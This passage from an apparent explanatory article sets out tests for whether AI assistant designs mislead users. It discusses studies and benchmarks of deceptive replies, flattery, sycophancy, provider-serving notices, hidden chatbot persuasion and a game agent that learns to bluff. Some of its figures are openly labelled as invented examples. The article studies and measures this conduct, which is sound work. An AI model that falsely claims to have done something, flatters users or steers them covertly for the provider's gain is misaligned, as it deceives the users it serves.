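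A provider that measured only recognition would have concluded that the warnings failed. The warnings may also have made people suspicious of everything the assistant recommended, a possibility that an irrelevant notice helps to rule out. The more demanding versions, which briefed people in advance or required a written response to warnings, had no significant effect.

A small effect is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51%, a provider would need about 39,000 people in each group. A large company could find that many among its own users, but most outside researchers could not recruit enough people.

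### Whether users accept it once they know

In the endorsement test, the provider explains the design to people who have used it and asks whether they accept it. It is better to ask before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the provider waits until the insurers have decided, and 32 of 200 people (16%) say the original reply was acceptable. That includes 30 of the 120 whose claims were paid (25%) but only two of the 80 whose claims were refused (2.5%). Everyone received the same reply, so the difference reflects luck.

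People sometimes prefer a reply they recognise as manipulative. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios. Each scenario paired a manipulative reply with a neutral one, and the researchers did not tell participants in advance that either was manipulative. Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of the 374 comparisons, but in 57 of those (18%) they still preferred the manipulative reply. Only one of 31 preferred a reply with unrequested product recommendations, but ten of 19 preferred one that gave them the contents of a paywalled article without revealing where it came from.

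The recognition figures are uncertain. Recognising 310 of 374 works out to about nine of the 11 patterns per person, but the paper also gives an average of 7.5. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern. Of the 34 people, 31 spotted the product recommendations and 17 spotted the excessive flattery. Both were presumably easier to spot with a neutral reply alongside, which users of a real assistant don't have.

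Participants seem to have thought through some of the 57 preferences. One knew that a flattering estimate of their IQ was inflated and liked having a definite number anyway. In other cases, they stopped approving once they reflected. Another participant found it "heart-warming" when the assistant praised a user for stopping their medication, then felt deceived after comparing this with the more responsible reply. The endorsement test should therefore show people both versions before asking which they accept.

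### Whether an honest version would be as simple

Providers often defend a misleading design on the grounds that the truth would be too complicated. The alternative test checks this by comparing the design with an honest version of similar length and tone. Here are two replies to the traveller, each 15 words long:

- "I checked your policy. You're covered, because your father's illness counts as a valid reason."
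- "I couldn't open your policy. Most cover a parent's illness, but check yours before deciding."

Suppose people read one of two versions of an assistant's reply, which differ only in that the first includes a false sentence. Both versions take six seconds to read, and people rate their clarity at 6.1 and 5.9 out of 7. But 85% of those who read the first version wrongly think the assistant read their policy, compared with 10% of those who read the second. The false sentence barely improves clarity, so the provider can't defend it as a simplification.

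Shi and colleagues built their pairs by a similar rule, with each neutral reply answering the same question without the manipulative cue. A poor alternative can exaggerate the effect of manipulation, as the neutral farewell in the study of companion apps probably did. A provider that wanted to keep a misleading feature could also understate its effect by comparing it with a screen full of technical warnings. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore write the honest alternative.

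Some benefits may also depend on the false belief. Patients might not try as hard with an arm-rehabilitation robot that showed accurate readings. The lack of an equally good honest version doesn't by itself justify the deception, but it makes the patient's permission more important.

### Whose gain the design follows

Users and providers often gain from the same design, so the incentive test has to look for cases where their interests diverge. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, summarises a framework by Carroll and colleagues that analyses manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In that framework, training that rewards something such as engagement can produce manipulation that no designer intended.

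Suppose the provider's records contain 1,000 failed document searches. In 400 cases, the file was too large for the free plan, so telling the user might sell an upgrade. In the other 600, the provider's servers were at fault, so telling the user would only make the company look bad. Users needed to know about both kinds of failure. The assistant told them in 380 of the 400 cases (95%) but in only 30 of the 600 (5%).

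That is strong evidence that the design follows what benefits the provider, but an innocent explanation could be that oversized files are easier to detect than server faults. The provider could check whether its software had recorded the server faults before sending the replies. An outsider could test the oversized-file case by uploading large files, but would struggle to cause a server fault.

A causal definition of deception by Ward and colleagues makes the idea of intention more exact. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply it to simple games between a speaker S and a target T. S deceives T about a claim φ if three conditions hold:

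(S intentionally causes T's decision) ∧ (T believes φ, and φ is false) ∧ (S does not believe φ)

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so it can apply to software. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

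In one game, S is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. S knows its type and either defends or retreats. T sees only that choice and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets two points for not being attacked and one for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If S always defends, T never attacks, and S averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. If S is honest and retreats whenever it is weak, T attacks when S retreats, and S averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Bluffing scores slightly higher. But if T were certain never to attack, the honest strategy would average 3, and S would switch to it. S therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, which makes the deception intentional.

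The same test applies to a provider. The false sentence "I checked your policy" is there to keep users satisfied if the company would drop it once an honest reply was certain to satisfy them just as well. If a model learned the sentence in preference training, researchers could retrain it with equal rewards for the honest and false versions and see whether the sentence becomes rarer.

Oddly, under this definition of belief, a user who would have refused the voucher anyway does not count as believing that the assistant read her policy, even if she would say it had when asked. It makes materiality part of belief, while the five tests measure the two separately. The definition is also hard to apply outside a game, because it requires knowing what each side wants and how each would act in other circumstances.

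Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways of preventing deception. In a second game, S could gain points only by influencing T's decision. Honest information earned some points, but misleading T occasionally earned more. Removing S's influence over T during training prevented deception, but neither player learned anything useful. Rejecting only the deceptive strategies left S free to give honest advice. A provider likewise shouldn't try to remove all of its assistant's influence on people, since good advice also influences them.

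### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Experiments can't settle whether that definition is right, but they can show whether an influence stops working once people know about it. If manipulative influences always did, the materiality test would catch every case.

Telling people about a nudge often doesn't stop it from influencing them. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as selecting one option in advance. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people complete hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care with one option already selected. The selection still influenced people who had been told about it. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested a preselected contribution to climate protection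 and found that telling people about the default's possible influence or its purpose did not significantly weaken its effect.

Labels on persuasive chatbots have had mixed results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the assistant's influence on people's choices. In the British experiment on political opinions, disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim made it less persuasive.

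*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied hidden and open persuasion in the same experiment. The researchers built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. Then, for eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. A control group received neither kind of persuasion.

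| | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the text naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

Changes are measured in the direction the chatbot argued, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The difference is large, but the groups differed in more than whether the persuasion was hidden. About 40% of the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The hidden messages were also shorter and often came weeks before the survey, while the open conversation came immediately before it. Adjusting for people the hidden arguments never reached raises the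 effect only to 0.068 standard deviations, so low exposure isn't the whole explanation. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same arguments and tell only one of them about the chatbot's aim.

The study shows that people can notice persuasion and still change their minds. Participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that chatted about autumn. This is not evidence that manipulation works better in the open, because an open argument may give people good reasons to change their minds. The hidden persuasion was also not completely hidden, since users in that group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

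These results affect how to read the materiality test. If disclosure changes a decision more than an irrelevant notice does, the hidden fact probably mattered. If it changes nothing, either the fact was unimportant or the influence works even on people who know about it. The provider can tell which by adding a group that sees a version without the influence, such as a neutral list of products instead of a sales pitch. If the neutral list changes people's choices but adding a "Sponsored" label to the pitch doesn't, the pitch is steering them and the label isn't protecting them.

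The endorsement test has a similar problem. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded may approve of the persuasion because they now agree with it. General questions about trust won't reveal such influence. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people in the hidden group trusted the platform about as much as the others did. A better test is to describe the design to people who haven't used it and ask whether they would want it. A habitually late person who asks a map app to exaggerate journey times has endorsed the trick in advance, so it doesn't matter much if the exaggeration still works on them.

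### Reading the results together

Neither a single test result nor the number of failed tests settles whether a design is acceptable. The next table, whose results are also invented, compares the insurance reply with an unannounced backup model that suggests dinner ideas.

| Test | Insurance reply | Backup model for dinner ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 85% think it read their policy | 90% think their chosen model answered |
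| Materiality | 40 more people in 100 open the policy | 1 more in 100 asks for another recipe |
| Endorsement | 16% accept it | 80% accept it |
| Alternative | An honest reply is just as short | A small label would be almost as simple |
| Incentive | Notices appear mainly when they could sell something | The switch saves money, but also spares users an error message |

More people are wrong about the dinner ideas, but the mistake has almost no effect on what they do. The backup model is therefore close to a helpful abstraction, and a label one click away would serve the 20% who object. The insurance reply causes a false belief that changes a decision, so the provider needs a strong justification, which it lacks because few users accept the reply and an honest version is just as simple. The incentive result is the best reason to suspect manipulation as well as careless design.

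A design can also pass the belief test and still be manipulative. Klenk's health assistant, for example, shames people about their meals but need not say anything false. To detect this, the provider would have to use the other four tests, especially by checking whether people eat differently when they get an equally informative message that doesn't shame them.

### Benchmarks and their judges

Experiments with people are too slow to repeat for every new model, so researchers also use automated benchmarks. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI with 660 prompts in six categories. The categories are based mainly on the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions. Three of the models also judged whether each reply contained a dark pattern.

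| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand bias: favouring the company's own products | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| User retention: acting like a friend | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Anthropomorphism: presenting itself as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Harmful generation: writing dangerous or offensive material | 56% | 50% | 55% |
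| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while rewording it | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| Average | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The paper's headline average of 48% matches GPT-4o's judgements, which ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. When Claude judged the same replies, the average was a third lower. The paper also found signs that Gemini was lenient towards its own family of models when judging brand bias.

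Human annotators checked 1,680 examples. The paper measures agreement between automated judges and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on harmful generation but 0.42 on sneaking, the category closest to simplification. The automated judge was therefore weakest where the difference between shortening a text and distorting it matters most.

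Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the percentages don't measure how often these patterns occur in everyday use. In many of the user-retention prompts, for example, a lonely user asks for friendship. Harmful generation also doesn't fit well with the other categories, since a model can write a dangerous essay on request without misleading the user. All 14 models are now old, but DarkBench+, the later version that covers displays of reasoning, tested newer ones.

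Other recent benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (2026) covers 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios with 13 models. The largest, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), draws 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour from 26 existing benchmarks and expert proposals. It includes 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for that.

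The models did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3% of conversations, often because they did a student's work instead of teaching. Doing the work may be bad for the student, but it isn't necessarily manipulative, so a low ImpactBench score doesn't measure deception. Another language model played the user and tried to make the tested model fail. Reviewers thought this simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 61 of 86 conversations.

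ImpactBench's judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models tested. When the researchers gave it the same 240 conversations three times, it reached the same verdict all three times in only 82.5% of them. Most human experts agreed with its verdicts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.67. The judge is reliable enough to find large differences between models, but its errors can badly distort estimates of rare behaviour.

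Suppose a model misleads users in 5% of replies, and a judge catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. The judge will report a rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%, and about two-thirds of the replies it flags will be honest. If people check a random sample of the replies, researchers can estimate both kinds of error and correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

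In this example, that gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. The correction adjusts the overall rate but doesn't identify which flagged replies were misleading.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's view, which a benchmark without people can't measure. That is true of success, but a provider also needs to know how often its model attempts manipulation. The provider can use benchmarks to find suspicious replies cheaply, then run the belief and materiality tests on those replies with real users.

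Most benchmarks also test the model alone, not the product built around it. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. The model in the traveller's case might have passed such a benchmark, because the editing step added "I checked your policy" after the model had answered. To catch that, a tester would have to make the document search fail on purpose and judge the text the user sees.
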